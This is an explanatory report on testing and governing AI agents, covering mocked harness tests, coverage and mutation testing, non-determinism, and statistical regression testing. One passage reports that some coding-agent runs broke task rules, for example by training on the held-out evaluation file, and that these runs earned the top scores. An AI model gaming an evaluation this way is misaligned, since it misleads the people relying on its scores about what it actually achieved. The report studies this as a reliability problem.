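# Software engineering governance for AI agents: testing, change control, logging and ownership

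## What production software controls assume, and how an AI agent is built

Production software is software that people outside the development team rely on for real work, such as the program that takes payments for an online shop. Companies keep it dependable by testing it, controlling changes to it, logging what it does and naming someone responsible for it. Engineers developed these practices for programs in which a programmer had written every step in advance. An AI agent instead relies on a language model, a program that generates text by repeatedly predicting what comes next. The model chooses a series of actions and carries them out through software tools, and nobody writes the sequence beforehand.

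### The four practices

Testing means running software on chosen inputs and checking the results. A developer at the shop might write a test to check that a customer who returns a $40 order gets $40 back, and have a computer rerun it after every edit to the refund code. Micco (2016), in *Flaky Tests at Google and How We Mitigate Them*, wrote that Google required all of a project's tests to pass before a developer submitted new code, and again before the project's release. The rule works because, as Listfield (2017) wrote in *Where do our flaky tests come from?*, a test failing on code that used to pass it is a strong signal of a new problem in the code.

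Change control governs how an edit reaches production. Suppose a developer shortens the shop's return period from 60 days to 30. A colleague reads the edited line, the tests run, and a version-control system records who changed what and when. If complaints come in, the company can go back to the earlier version, which engineers call a rollback. Similarly, when the shop uses outside code, it picks a numbered version of a supplier's library and tests it before adopting it.

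Logging means having software write a time-stamped record as it works. For example, if a customer reports two refunds for one return, an engineer can search the log, find two identical requests a second apart, and work out that the refund button accepted a double click.

Ownership means a named person or team is responsible for a system in production and has the authority to change or stop it. If refunds start failing at three in the morning, an alarm wakes an engineer on the payments team, who can switch refunds off without asking anyone.

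### The parts of an agent

Many programs use a language model without being agents. Anthropic's *Building Effective AI Agents* contrasts agents with workflows, in which predefined code paths determine when the program calls the model and what happens to the answer. In an agent, the model's output determines the next step, and the results of that step feed into the following one.

For example, a customer support agent at the same shop looks up orders and issues refunds of up to $100. Staff must approve larger refunds. *What can agents actually do?*, a practitioner's blog post, uses this rule as an example. The agent has five parts.

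A provider such as OpenAI or Anthropic usually hosts the model, and the shop, as the deployer, sends it text over the internet and receives text back. The prompt is the text the model receives, beginning with the shop's standing instructions on tone, refund policy and when to involve a person. Tools are ordinary functions. The shop's agent has one that looks up an order, one that issues a refund and one that passes the case to staff, and the model receives only a name, a description and a list of arguments for each. Memory holds facts that should outlast a conversation, such as a customer's preferred delivery address. Shazal and Koen (2026), in *A guide to the anatomy of effective commerce agents*, recommend keeping these as short labelled records in the company's own database. The harness is the conventional code that connects these parts: it builds the prompt, runs the tools, stores the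 memory and enforces limits.

In *Unrolling the Codex agent loop*, Bolin (2026) describes first-hand how these parts work together in Codex, OpenAI's coding agent. The support agent's loop has the same structure. A customer writes that the kettle in order A173 arrived cracked and asks for a refund. The harness combines the instructions, the tool descriptions, anything relevant from memory and the customer's message into one prompt and sends it to the model. The model can return either a final message or a request for a tool call. Here it returns a request to run the order lookup with the argument A173.

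That request is only text in an agreed format. The model has no connection to the order database, so the harness reads the request, runs the query and appends the result to the prompt, which shows one kettle, bought for $38 and delivered on Tuesday. It then sends the whole extended prompt back to the model. The second output is a request to refund $38. The harness checks the amount against the $100 limit, calls the payment system and appends the confirmation. The third output is a message telling the customer that the money is on its way. It contains no tool call, so the loop ends. The run's trace is the ordered record of its three model calls and two tool calls.

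Bolin explains that Codex sends the entire history with every call, and that each prompt begins with an exact copy of the previous one. When the history grows too long for the model's input limit, the harness replaces it with a shorter version. At each step, the model therefore works from the text the harness supplies, which includes the model's own earlier output.

The harness determines how much power the model's output has over money. Shazal and Koen recommend a stricter design than a $100 limit, in which no tool call moves money. The agent can only propose a refund, and a person or a fixed policy applies it.

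### Where variation enters

*The Token Not Taken* (Hydari and Iqbal, 2026) describes one round of this loop as a chain of state, output, action, observation and new state. The state covers the goal, the conversation, memory, the available tools and the condition of the outside world. The model turns the state into an output, the harness interprets the output as an action, and the world returns an observation that depends on the action and on conditions at that moment. Non-determinism, meaning that identical inputs can produce different outputs, can enter at several links, and fixing one link does not fix the others.

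Sampling is the most familiar source. A model generates text in tokens, which are words or pieces of words. At each position it computes a score *z* for every token in its vocabulary, typically tens or hundreds of thousands of them. A formula converts the scores into probabilities, and the software then draws one token at random according to those probabilities. Temperature, written *T*, is the setting that controls how strongly the draw favours high scores:

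*p*ᵢ = exp(*z*ᵢ / *T*) / Σⱼ exp(*z*ⱼ / *T*)

Hydari and Iqbal illustrate this with a support agent facing a refund request. They treat each of four possible first actions as a single token and give each a made-up score.

| First action | Score | *T* = 0.5 | *T* = 1 | *T* = 2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Look up the order | 2.5 | 86.9% | 63.7% | 45.3% |
| Escalate to staff | 1.35 | 8.7% | 20.2% | 25.5% |
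| Ask a clarifying question | 1.0 | 4.3% | 14.2% | 21.4% |
| Deny the request | −1.0 | 0.1% | 1.9% | 7.9% |

With these scores and a temperature of 1, about 36% of runs would open with something other than an order lookup, and 1.9% would open with a refusal. The draw is repeatable in principle, because computers produce "random" numbers from a starting value, the seed, and the same seed under exactly the same conditions gives the same tokens.

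Developers can try to remove sampling by setting the temperature to 0. The formula would then divide by zero, so software takes the top-scoring token every time instead. Even so, Anthropic tells developers in its documentation that results at 0.0 "will not be fully deterministic". Some models do not offer this choice. The temperature setting has no effect on Claude Opus 4.7, according to the documentation of OpenRouter, a service that passes requests on to many providers.

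The variation that remains at temperature 0 comes from arithmetic. Computers hold numbers to a limited precision and round after each addition, so the order of addition can change the result. For example, a computer may evaluate (0.1 + 10²⁰) − 10²⁰ as 0 but 0.1 + (10²⁰ − 10²⁰) as 0.1. Thinking Machines Lab's *Defeating Nondeterminism in LLM Inference*, from September 2025, traced how this affects users. A provider's servers process many customers' requests together in a batch. The order in which they sum long lists of numbers depends partly on the size of the batch, which varies with how busy the service is. The server would return the same answer given the same batch, but no single customer controls who else is using the service. The resulting differences are tiny, but when two tokens have almost equal scores, they can change which one scores higher.

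The lab sent one model the request "Tell me about Richard Feynman" 1,000 times at temperature 0 and got 80 different answers. The first 102 tokens were the same in all 1,000 answers. At the 103rd, 992 answers gave Feynman's birthplace as "Queens, New York" and 8 as "New York City". After the lab rewrote the routines so that batch size no longer affected the order of addition, all 1,000 answers were identical.

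This cause has a known fix, but it slows the model down. In the lab's test on a smaller model, the improved version of the new routines increased the time for a job from 26 seconds to 42, or by 62%. *Reproducibility is the New Copyleft* (2026) reports an overhead of about 34% after further work by the team behind SGLang, an open-source program for serving models. *LLM-42* (2026) still calls the approach a poor fit for real serving systems, partly because someone has to maintain a second set of low-level routines purely for determinism. As recently as November 2026, *How Much Determinism Can Fine-Tuning Buy?* (2026) listed regression suites, the tests that developers rerun after a change to catch anything it broke, among the tools built on the false assumption that temperature 0 is repeatable.

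The systems outside the model also vary. Between two runs of the kettle request, the order's status may change from shipped to delivered, the payment system may time out, or a search of the policy documents may return a different page. Hydari and Iqbal point out that no seed or temperature setting can keep a database row from changing.

Small differences then grow, because each token becomes part of the input for the next token and each tool result becomes part of the input for the next model call. *On Randomness in Agentic Evals* (Bjarnason, Silva and Monperrus, 2026) compared two runs of a coding agent on the same repair task at temperature 0. The runs matched for 93 tokens, then one continued with a plan to "search for the Paginator class" and the other with a plan to "check the Django source code". The first run searched inside one file and put its fix in the wrong place, which broke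 the program. The second searched the whole directory, found the right place and solved the task. For another model in the study, lowering the temperature from 1 to 0 delayed the median split between two runs from token 5 to token 56 but did not prevent it.

Longer runs make this worse. If each step has an independent 2% chance of leaving the usual path, a 5-step run stays on the path about 90% of the time (0.98⁵), and a 40-step run about 45% of the time (0.98⁴⁰).

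Much of this variation is harmless. Two replies that word the same refund differently serve the customer with the broken kettle equally well. The variation matters to the shop when it changes the action taken, as when the agent pays $38 in one run and refuses in another.

### Six assumptions behind the controls

The four practices rest on assumptions that engineers seldom spell out, because conventional programs mostly satisfy them.

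1. The same input gives the same output. Huo, Pan and Roychoudhury (2026), in *Towards Risk-free AI Agent Deployment*, describe traditional software in just these terms. Without this assumption, a single passing test is weak evidence about the next run.

2. Someone knows the correct output in advance. For the $40 return it is $40. For a reply to an annoyed customer, many wordings would do and so would several sequences of tool calls; Anthropic advises developers who evaluate agents not to insist on one route to the answer. Huo and colleagues call correctness in agents "distributional rather than point-valued".

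3. A reviewer can judge a change's effect from what the developer edited. A shorter return period touches one rule. A new sentence in the prompt goes into every model call, whatever the customer has asked about. Shazal and Koen warn that the behaviour that gets worse is often not the behaviour the team set out to change.

4. Dependencies change only when someone updates them. Chishti, Oyinloye and Li (2026), in *Test Before You Deploy*, argue that hosted models violate this one, since a provider can alter a model while its name and web address stay the same.

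5. A record of the steps explains the result. The engineer who found the double click could read the log beside the code and see why the shop paid twice. An agent's trace contains the refund request, but no line of code that made the model produce it. Huo and colleagues add that a conventional program typically raises an error at the point of failure, whereas an agent may misread an instruction at the first step and carry on to a wrong result many steps later.

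6. Every action traces to a person who decided it. Before the shop had an agent, either a clerk approved a refund or a programmer wrote the rule that granted it. With the agent, staff wrote the instructions and set the $100 limit, but no one decided that this customer should have $38 for this kettle.

### A difference of degree?

An experienced engineer could fairly object that ordinary software never met the assumptions on this list. Two customers can try to buy the last kettle in stock at the same instant, and who gets it depends on timing that no programmer controls. Networks drop messages and servers run out of memory.

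Engineers call a test flaky if it both passes and fails on the same code. In 2016, Micco reported that about 1.5% of all test runs at Google gave a flaky result and that almost 16% of tests were flaky to some degree. Of the changes from passing to failing, 84% involved a flaky test. A typical project had around 1,000 tests, so about 15 would fail each time because of flakiness, and developers learned to disregard failures, including real ones. The causes included concurrency (several processes running at once), faulty infrastructure and unreliable third-party code. Google removed flaky tests at about the same rate as its developers introduced new ones.

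Engineers kept testing despite flaky tests. Google reran failed tests automatically, tracked how flaky each test was, and removed the worst ones from the release process until someone repaired them. Chishti and colleagues, who want new controls for language models, concede that software teams have long managed services that behave non-deterministically. Huo and colleagues themselves liken an agent test that passes on one run and fails on the next to a flaky test.

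On the first assumption, this objection is largely right. Engineers have worked with imperfect repeatability for decades, and Thinking Machines Lab showed that they can remove the part due to batching if they are willing to pay for it. But repeatability matters less for an agent than for a payment program. Turning off sampling can make the agent worse: Bjarnason and colleagues found that one coding model solved 31.4% of tasks at a temperature of 1 and 20.4% at 0, though another model showed no significant difference. A perfectly repeatable agent could also still be hard to predict, because customers do not send identical messages. Bjarnason and colleagues cite several studies in which changes to spacing or punctuation that left the meaning intact substantially shifted models' performance. An agent that always gives the same answer to the same text might still refund one customer and refuse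 another who phrased the complaint differently. Repeatability would also not make the second, third and sixth assumptions hold any better.

The standard remedy for flaky tests also works poorly for AI agents. Google let developers mark a test as flaky, so that it reported a failure only after failing three times in a row. That makes sense when the code is probably sound and the test is unreliable. But suppose a support agent wrongly refuses one valid refund in five. The chance of three wrong refusals in a row is 0.2³, or 0.8%, so the agent would pass 99.2% of the time while still refusing a fifth of customers with valid claims, because each customer gets only one run.

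## Testing the ordinary code around the model

The harness around an agent's model is a conventional program. If a request to refund $380 gets past the shop's $100 limit once, the same request will get past it again in the same circumstances. Developers can so test the harness with established methods, provided they keep the model's variation out of the test. There can be a lot of code to test. *Complex Agents, Shallow Tests* (Xiong, Ge and colleagues, 2026) reports that the harness of OpenClaw, a popular general-purpose agent, has more than 196,000 lines.

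### Replacing the model with a script

A mock is a stand-in for a real component during a test. It accepts the same calls and returns answers that the developer fixed in advance. LangChain's *Unit testing*, part of the documentation for a widely used open-source agent framework, recommends replacing the model with a mock that returns scripted text, tool calls and errors. The tests then run quickly, incur no model fees and give the same result every time.

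A unit test checks one small piece of a program. Hasan, Li and colleagues (2025), in *An Empirical Study of Testing Practices in Open Source AI Agent Frameworks*, describe its usual structure as arrange, act and assert: set up the conditions, run the code and check the result. The same structure works for a test of the whole loop. For the customer with the cracked kettle, it might look like this:

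```python
def test_small_refund():
    # Arrange
    model = MockModel([
        tool_call("look_up_order", order="A173"),
        tool_call("issue_refund", order="A173", amount=38),
        final_message("Your refund is on its way."),
    ])
    orders = {"A173": {"item": "kettle", "price": 38}}
    payments = Mock()

    # Act
    run_agent(model, orders, payments,
              "The kettle in order A173 arrived cracked.")

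    # Assert
    payments.refund.assert_called_once_with(order="A173", amount=38)
```

The first part scripts three model outputs and supplies a one-line order table and a mock payment system. The second part gives the customer's message to the real harness, which runs its usual loop. The mock model ignores each prompt and returns the next scripted output. When the refund request comes, the harness checks the amount against the limit and calls the mock payment system. The last line of the test passes only if the harness called the payment system exactly once, with the right order and amount.

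This test shows that the harness correctly carries out the choice to give the refund, but not that a real model would make that choice, because the developer wrote it into the script. Pydantic's *Unit testing*, the documentation for another agent framework, likewise explains that unit tests cover tools, output validation and failure handling, but not whether the model's answers are good.

The developer can create further tests by making small changes to the script. If the second output is a request for $380, the developer asserts that the payment system received no call and that staff received the case. A real model might produce that request once in thousands of runs, but the test can produce it on demand. If the mock payment system reports a time-out, the developer can check that the harness does not pay twice when it retries.

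Tools need their own tests, which run without a model. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) gives the example of a web search tool, whose tests check that it calls the search service once with the expected arguments, rejects an empty query and returns an error message if the connection fails.

### Layers of tests

Engineers often arrange tests as a pyramid, with many quick tests of single parts at the bottom, fewer tests of how the parts work together in the middle, and a few tests of the complete system at the top. *Automated structural testing of LLM-based agents* (Kohl, Kruse and colleagues, 2026), by a team from BMW and Amazon Web Services, adapts the pyramid to agents. For the shop, the bottom layer would test the refund and order lookup functions. The middle layer would run the harness and its tools with a scripted model, as in the kettle test. The top layer would run the whole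 agent with the real model, as a customer would use it. Each layer runs only if the one below has passed, so a broken refund function stops a release before the shop pays for any model calls.

Kohl and colleagues call their approach structural testing, because it examines what happens inside the agent as well as its final answer. It combines mocks with assertions that look for particular entries in a run's trace. In one example, a customer gives a new phone number to a prototype assistant for drivers, and the test asserts that the trace contains a call to the customer update tool with that number. The test does not depend on the wording of the reply, so developers can reuse it with the customer's message in German or Chinese.

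Another of their tests starts with a scripted conversation and then switches to the real model when the customer asks for winter tyres. This lets developers reach a particular point in a long conversation without relying on the model to get there. But both tests use the real model for at least part of the run, so their results can again vary.

The evidence that structural testing improves agents is qualitative. Kohl and colleagues report that their developers found the causes of failures faster and wrote tests that were easier to maintain. They did not compare projects with and without the method, and they say a large-scale study is needed to measure its benefits.

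### Measuring what the tests check

Tests may pass without running much of the program. In an example from Pydantic's *Testing and Evals*, the framework's standard mock calls a weather tool with a date in the past, so the test doesn't run the function that fetches a forecast. To test that function, the developer has to script a second call with a suitable date.

Coverage measures this kind of gap. Line coverage is the share of a program's executable lines that run during the tests. Branch coverage is the share of the possible outcomes of its decisions that the tests exercise. The shop's refund limit might consist of this code:

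```python
if amount <= 100:
    pay(order, amount)
else:
    pass_to_staff(order)
```

The $38 test runs two of the three executable lines (the comparison and the payment) and one of the two branches. Adding the $380 test brings line and branch coverage to 100%.

Tests with full coverage can still miss a mistake. Suppose a developer types `<` instead of `<=`. Both tests still pass, but the harness now sends refunds of exactly $100 to staff. Mutation testing looks for such gaps in the tests by introducing small errors on purpose. A tool makes one change, such as replacing `<=` with `<`, and runs the tests again. If a test fails, it has "killed" the altered program, or mutant. A third test with a refund of exactly $100 would kill this mutant. The mutation score is the share of mutants that the tests kill.

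### How well developers test agent harnesses

Xiong and colleagues applied these measures to ten agents, each with at least 10,000 stars (users' bookmarks) on the code-sharing site GitHub. They focused mainly on the harness code that depends on model output. To find it, they wrote a program that marks every place where the harness receives model output. The program follows that output through variables, function calls and returned results, and also marks any code that runs only when a condition on the output holds. It continues until it finds nothing new. In the shop's harness, it would mark every line of the refund check, because the model supplies the amount, but not the code that loads the payment system's password.

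On average, this model-dependent code made up 22% of the lines and 32% of the branches. The agents' existing tests covered less than half of it:

| Agent | Main use | Lines covered | Branches covered | Mutation score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| RD-Agent | Data-driven research | 5% | 7% | 4% |
| GPT Researcher | Research synthesis | 11% | 11% | 4% |
| Aider | Coding | 54% | 49% | 35% |
| OpenClaw | General purpose | 57% | 51% | 53% |
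| Kimi Code | Coding | 93% | 83% | 71% |
| Average of all ten | | 44% | 41% | 34% |

The tests never ran the code containing 38% of the mutants. They ran another 26% of the mutants without detecting the errors. Catching the first group requires more tests, and catching the second requires better assertions.

Developers did not neglect this code much more than the rest. Across the ten complete codebases, tests covered only 49% of lines and 37% of branches. Kimi Code's results show that a large agent can have high coverage.

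All ten projects use mocks extensively, so mocks alone do not explain the difference. Testing is difficult because a model's output passes through several components, each of which requires data in a certain form and events in a certain order. To test a payment time-out late in a long conversation, after the harness has shortened the history, the shop's developer has to script a valid refund request, an error with the same identifier as that request, and a shortened history consistent with both. If one piece is wrong, the test may never reach the code being tested, or may fail in a situation that could not arise in production.

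Kimi Code's developers wrote reusable functions that produce valid model responses and sequences of events, along with small local servers that imitate the real ones. OpenClaw's developers also wrote many mocks, but theirs are more ad hoc, so developers have to set up the right conditions again for each new test.

Xiong and colleagues also examined a random sample of 700 decision points in the model-dependent code. Tests exercised every outcome at only 26% of these points and did not reach another 50% at all. Coverage was highest in code that handles tool calls, where tests exercised every outcome at 38% of decision points. A tool has a declared list of arguments, which makes it fairly easy to work out what to test. Full coverage was 18% for error recovery and 14% for the code that coordinates the agent's steps, where the right test depends on everything that has happened earlier in the run.

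The team then built HarnessTester, which uses a language model to write the missing tests. It tells the model to respect the harness's internal requirements and lets the model look up the relevant definitions in the code. HarnessTester found 122 bugs in recent versions of the agents, 88 of them new. Developers had confirmed 69 of the new bugs by the time the team submitted its paper. The team could not report another 11 because the project had closed its public issue tracker.

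One confirmed bug was in Browser Use, an agent that operates a web browser. Before saving the agent's history to a file, the harness replaces passwords and other secrets with labels. The code replaced secrets in a list but missed those in a list inside another list, so they stayed in the file. The bug has nothing to do with the quality of the model, and a conventional test can catch it.

In a separate trial on 250 bugs that developers had already fixed, HarnessTester found only 43 (17%), even though the team told it which functions to test. The better of two general-purpose test generators found 2.

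### Bugs in shared frameworks

Many companies build their harness on a framework such as LangChain and inherit the framework's bugs. *LOGICHUNTER* (Long, Zhao and Wang, 2026) tested LangChain, LlamaIndex and CrewAI with a program that generates valid but unusual inputs and adds assertions about the expected results. It found 40 previously unknown bugs. The frameworks' developers confirmed 30 and fixed 26.

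In 32 of the 40 cases, the framework behaved incorrectly without reporting an error. For example, some conversions turned an empty value into a missing one. Such failures are hard to find automatically because a test needs a correct result to compare against. A test can also fail because the test itself is wrong. In a sample of 1,000 failed tests, Long and colleagues found only 28 that revealed real framework bugs. Their program therefore uses an AI judge that reads the documentation, inspects the source code and runs further checks before it reports a bug.

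The bugs had conventional causes, such as unhandled edge cases and incomplete implementations of documented features. Fourteen of them affected connections to models and other outside services, and four affected the reading of tool calls and other output. These bugs are a reason for the shop to keep the real framework in its middle layer of tests. If the framework drops the amount from a refund request, a test that replaces the framework with a mock will not detect the error.

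### What a scripted response leaves out

A test with a mock model covers only responses that somebody thought of or recorded. In *Understanding Agent-Reactive Bugs at the Model-Harness Boundary*, Chen, Chen and colleagues (2026) collected 255 bugs from four projects, including OpenAI's Codex and Google's Gemini-CLI. Each bug appeared only after a particular kind of model response.

In one case, a model omitted an argument from a tool call, and the user received a raw programming error. In another, a model described a code change in a message that contained backticks, the marks programmers put around code. The harness passed the message to the command line, which treated the words between the backticks as a command and removed them from the message. In a third, the model returned an empty reply, and Gemini-CLI silently dropped the user's latest request.

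Developers can easily script each of these responses once someone has seen it, and the tests are worth having because the harness largely determines the consequences of a bad response. When a model supplied unexpected arguments, 11 of the 12 resulting bugs in LangChain were crashes, while in Gemini-CLI, 13 of 29 were loops in which the agent kept repeating a failed action. Developers can save the response that caused a failure and use it as a mock in later tests. That protects against the same response, but the next unexpected one may be quite different.

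A mock also returns its scripted answer whatever the prompt contains. If someone deleted the refund policy from the agent's instructions, the kettle test would still pass. Hasan and colleagues studied tests from 39 agent frameworks and 439 applications. They found that more than 70% of the testing effort went to tools, workflows and other conventional parts, while prompts appeared in about 1% of tests. Dai, Openja and Shin (2026), in *A Large-Scale Empirical Study of Quality Assurance Practices and Gaps*, likewise found a focus on basic functionality in 157 open-source agent projects. Hasan and colleagues call the lack of prompt tests a blind spot, and more tests with a mock model would not remove it.

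A script also doesn't show how often the real model gives a particular response. The mock in the kettle test requests the refund every time because a developer wrote it that way. The shop's tests could cover every line and kill every mutant even if the real model refused 200 of every 1,000 valid claims.

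## Testing behaviour that varies from run to run

To find out how often the refund agent turns down valid claims, the shop has to run it many times with the real model and count. If the agent handles 45 of 50 valid claims correctly, its estimated success rate is 90%, but another 50 claims might well have given 84% or 96%.

A confidence interval gives the range of true rates that fit such a result reasonably well. Bhardwaj (2026), in *AgentAssay*, describes a framework for regression-testing agents that uses the Wilson interval, which works well for small samples. For an observed rate *p* in *n* runs, its two ends are

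(*p* + *z*²/2*n* ± *z*√(*p*(1 − *p*)/*n* + *z*²/4*n*²)) / (1 + *z*²/*n*)

where *z* is 1.96 for 95% confidence. For 45 successes in 50 runs, the interval runs from 79% to 96%.

If the shop requires a success rate of 85%, it cannot tell from that interval whether the agent meets the requirement. AgentAssay therefore has three verdicts. An agent passes if the whole interval is at or above the requirement, and fails if the whole interval is below it. Otherwise the verdict is "inconclusive", and the shop can either pay for more runs or ask a person to decide. If the observed rate stays at 90%, 100 runs give an interval of 83% to 94%, which is still inconclusive. With 200 runs, the lower end is just above 85%, and the agent passes.

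### pass@1, pass@k and pass^k

Researchers report success rates in three ways. For a task on which the agent succeeds with probability *p*, pass@1 is simply *p*, the chance that a single attempt succeeds. The chance that at least one of *k* attempts succeeds is pass@k, and the chance that all *k* succeed is pass^k. If the attempts are independent,

pass@k = 1 − (1 − *p*)^*k*

pass^k = *p*^*k*

If an agent succeeds on 90% of runs, the chance that at least one of eight independent runs succeeds (pass@8) is above 99.99%, but the chance that all eight succeed (pass^8) is 0.9⁸, or about 43%.

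The right metric depends on whether a failed attempt can be discarded. A coding agent can try a repair five times and keep a version that passes the project's tests, so pass@5 fairly measures its usefulness. The shop can't do this because a wrong refund leaves the account before anyone can try again.

To estimate these quantities, testers run each task *N* times and count the successes, *c*. They then ask what share of all possible groups of *k* runs would have met the condition:

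pass@k ≈ 1 − C(*N* − *c*, *k*) / C(*N*, *k*)

pass^k ≈ C(*c*, *k*) / C(*N*, *k*)

Here C(*a*, *b*) is the number of ways to choose *b* items from *a*, and is zero if *b* is larger than *a*. Suppose the agent succeeds in 8 of 10 runs. There are 252 ways to choose five of those runs, and 56 of them contain only successes, so the estimate of pass^5 is 22%. Raising the success rate to the fifth power, 0.8⁵, gives 33%. *A Hierarchical Statistical Framework for Evaluating Agent Reliability* (Milletarì and Kundu, 2026) shows that this method overestimates pass^5 on average, because it in effect counts the same run more than once.

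For a set of tasks, testers make this calculation for each task and then average the results. The order matters because two agents with the same average success rate can have very different pass^8 scores. Suppose two versions of the refund agent each succeed 90% of the time on average. Version A has a 90% success rate on every kind of claim, while version B always succeeds on nine kinds and always fails on the tenth, such as gift-card claims. Version A has a pass^8 of 43% and version B has a pass^8 of 90%. Version B is also much easier to manage because the shop can send gift-card claims to staff, whereas nobody knows in advance which claims version A will fail.

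Real agents fall between these extremes. Bjarnason and colleagues ran two coding agents ten times on each task. In *One Success Isn't Reliability*, Li, Ko and colleagues (2026) ran newer models 20 times on each of 507 business tasks, such as refunding part of an order or updating an insurance claim. The last column of the table below shows what pass^k would be if every task had the same success rate.

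| Model | Tasks | *k* | pass@1 | pass^k | pass^k with equal tasks |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSWE-preview | Coding | 5 | 34.4% | 15.5% | 0.5% |
| Devstral-2 | Coding | 5 | 63.5% | 49.1% | 10.3% |
| Claude Opus 5 | Business | 20 | 66.5% | 47.5% | 0.03% |
| Kimi-K3 | Business | 20 | 57.4% | 17.6% | under 0.01% |
| Qwen3.8-27B | Business | 20 | 51.7% | 10.9% | under 0.01% |

Claude Opus 5 succeeded in all 20 attempts on nearly half of the tasks. Kimi-K3 was nine points behind on pass@1, the average success rate, but 30 points behind on pass^20, the share of tasks completed in all 20 attempts. A buyer who looked only at the average would think the two models were much closer than they are. Qwen3.8-27B succeeded at least once in 20 attempts on 89% of tasks, so it can do most of this work, but not reliably.

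Test runs may also not be independent of each other. If the payment system goes down for an hour, every refund the agent attempts in that hour fails, so a hundred failed runs are evidence of only one problem. Testers can reduce this effect by spreading runs over different times of day.

### How far scores move by chance

Most published scores for agents come from running each task once. Bjarnason and colleagues tested how reliable these scores are. They combined three models with two harnesses and two temperature settings, and ran each combination ten times on SWE-bench Verified, a set of 500 software-repair tasks, for a total of 60,000 runs.

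For a given combination, the best and worst of the ten rounds differed by between 2.2 and 6.0 percentage points. Setting the temperature to 0 did not help. One agent's scores still ranged from 19.8% to 25.2%, with nothing changed between rounds. A developer who saw the lower score before an edit and the higher one after it might easily conclude that the edit had caused the improvement.

Their remedy is to repeat the whole round and average the scores. The standard deviation between rounds, which measures how far scores spread around their average, was typically 1.5 points. With that spread, detecting a true gain of 2 points takes about 9 rounds per agent (4,500 single runs), and detecting a gain of 1 point takes about 36 (18,000 runs). These figures allow a 5% chance of a false alarm and a 20% chance of missing a real gain.

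A team with one job faces a different kind of variation from a team averaging over 500 tasks. In *Identical Runs, Different Results*, Ariño de la Rubia and Pafka (2026) gave coding agents a single job, improving a program that predicts whether a flight will leave late. They scored each resulting program by the chance that it ranks a random late flight as riskier than a random punctual one. They ran each of the six combinations of three harnesses and two models 52 times.

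Repeated runs of the same harness and model typically had a standard deviation of 0.0107, which was larger than the 0.0095 gap between the best and worst pairings' averages. When Ariño de la Rubia and Pafka compared two harnesses on the same model using three runs of each, the weaker pairing came out ahead in 28% to 44% of all possible draws, compared with the 50% expected by chance.

The number of runs needed per pairing is approximately 16 × (standard deviation)² / (difference)², assuming 80% power. This formula reproduces the 9 and 36 rounds above. In a further comparison that included a larger model, telling the most different harnesses apart on a single model would take 39 to 113 runs of each harness.

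Keeping the best of three attempts still reliably produced a better program than a single attempt, once the researchers had rejected any that broke the task's rules. Ten of the 312 runs broke a data rule, for example by training on the file reserved for evaluation. These ten included the seven highest scores in the study, so a team choosing by score alone would have picked a run that broke the rules.

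### Sizing a regression test

Suppose the refund agent handles 93% of claims correctly, and a developer wants to shorten its prompt. The shop wants to know whether the new version is worse. It could block a harmless change (a false alarm) or release a harmful one (a miss). The test's power is its chance of detecting a real drop in accuracy of a given size.

The shop decides to accept a 5% chance of a false alarm, and wants 90% power to catch a fall of ten points, to 83%. The number of runs for each version is approximately

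*n* = (*z*₁ + *z*₂)² × 2*p̄*(1 − *p̄*) / *d*²

Here *p̄* is the average of the two success rates (0.88) and *d* is the difference between them (0.10). The values of *z*₁ and *z*₂ come from the normal distribution. *z*₁ is 1.645 for a one-sided 5% error, since the shop only cares about a fall, and *z*₂ is 1.282 for 90% power. The formula gives 8.56 × 0.2112 / 0.01, or 181 runs per version. Bhardwaj uses a similar formula that adds the two versions' separate variances, which gives 177.

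The cost of testing depends on the price of each run, which varies enormously. Bhardwaj's experiments cost $227 for 7,605 runs, about 3 cents each, but the paper puts a complex run on a leading model at $5 to $15.

| New success rate | Runs per version | Both versions at $0.03 a run | Both versions at $5 a run |
|---|---|---|---|
| 71% | 53 | $3 | $530 |
| 83% | 181 | $11 | $1,810 |
| 88% | 590 | $35 | $5,900 |
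| 91% | 3,152 | $189 | $31,520 |

The difference is squared in the formula, so small regressions take far more runs to detect than large ones. A collapse to 71% shows up after about 50 runs, while a fall of two points takes more than 3,000. Yet at a shop with 50,000 claims a year, that smaller fall means 1,000 more customers get the wrong answer each year. The shop can avoid nearly half the runs by reusing the old version's results and running only the new version, as long as nothing else has changed since.

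These numbers assume that each run uses a fresh claim from the range that customers really send. Running the same few claims over and over is not a substitute. Milletarì and Kundu express the reason as a sum. For *M* tasks with *N* runs each, the variance of the average score is

(variance between tasks) / *M* + (average variance between runs of a task) / (*M* × *N*)

Repeating each test more times shrinks only the second part. In a simulation with 20 tasks and 20 runs of each, the average score was 48%. Treating the 400 results as independent gave a standard error of 2.5 points, while the correct calculation gave 7.3. A team that made this mistake would think its estimate was almost three times as precise as it was. The shop would therefore do better to test 181 different claims once than 10 claims 18 times each. It should also use the same claims for both versions, so that differences in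 difficulty largely cancel out.

Repeated runs can show which tasks have got worse. Milletarì and Kundu compared a model before and after further training, using 20 runs per task. On 104 bank-support tasks, the average success rate rose from 48% to 62%, but the observed rate fell on 28 of them. Some of those falls will be due to chance, since the change on most tasks was within the margin of error. But a regression test based only on the average could pass a version that handles most claims better but no longer refunds one kind.

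Checking each kind of claim separately also raises the chance of a false alarm. With 50 separate tests and a 5% false-alarm rate in each, the chance of at least one false alarm is 1 − 0.95⁵⁰, or 92%, if the tests are independent. AgentAssay applies a standard correction, the Holm-Bonferroni method, which requires the strongest of the 50 results to meet a limit of 5%/50, or 0.1%, the next strongest 5%/49, and so on. This keeps the overall false-alarm rate at 5%, but each test needs more runs to reach the same power.

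To return a "fail", AgentAssay requires the observed fall to be statistically significant and also at least as large as the fall the team set out to detect. This sensibly avoids blocking a release over a tiny difference. However, if the team set out to detect a ten-point fall and the true fall is exactly ten points, the observed fall will be smaller than that about half the time. With 181 runs per version, the rule would then return "fail" in about 50% of cases, "inconclusive" in 40% and "pass" in 10%. A team that wants a "fail" 90% of the time should set the minimum observed fall well below the fall it is trying to catch.

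### Stopping early

A fixed test of 181 runs is wasteful if the new version fails 15 of its first 20 claims. Sequential testing lets the shop check the results after every run and stop once they are clear enough. AgentAssay uses the sequential probability ratio test, which the statistician Abraham Wald developed in the 1940s.

Suppose the shop would accept a success rate of 90% but not 80%, and uses the test to tell the two apart. The test keeps a running score that starts at zero. A success is slightly more likely if the true rate is 90%, so each success subtracts ln(0.9/0.8), or 0.118. A failure is twice as likely if the true rate is 80%, so each failure adds ln(0.2/0.1), or 0.693. One failure therefore cancels out about six successes.

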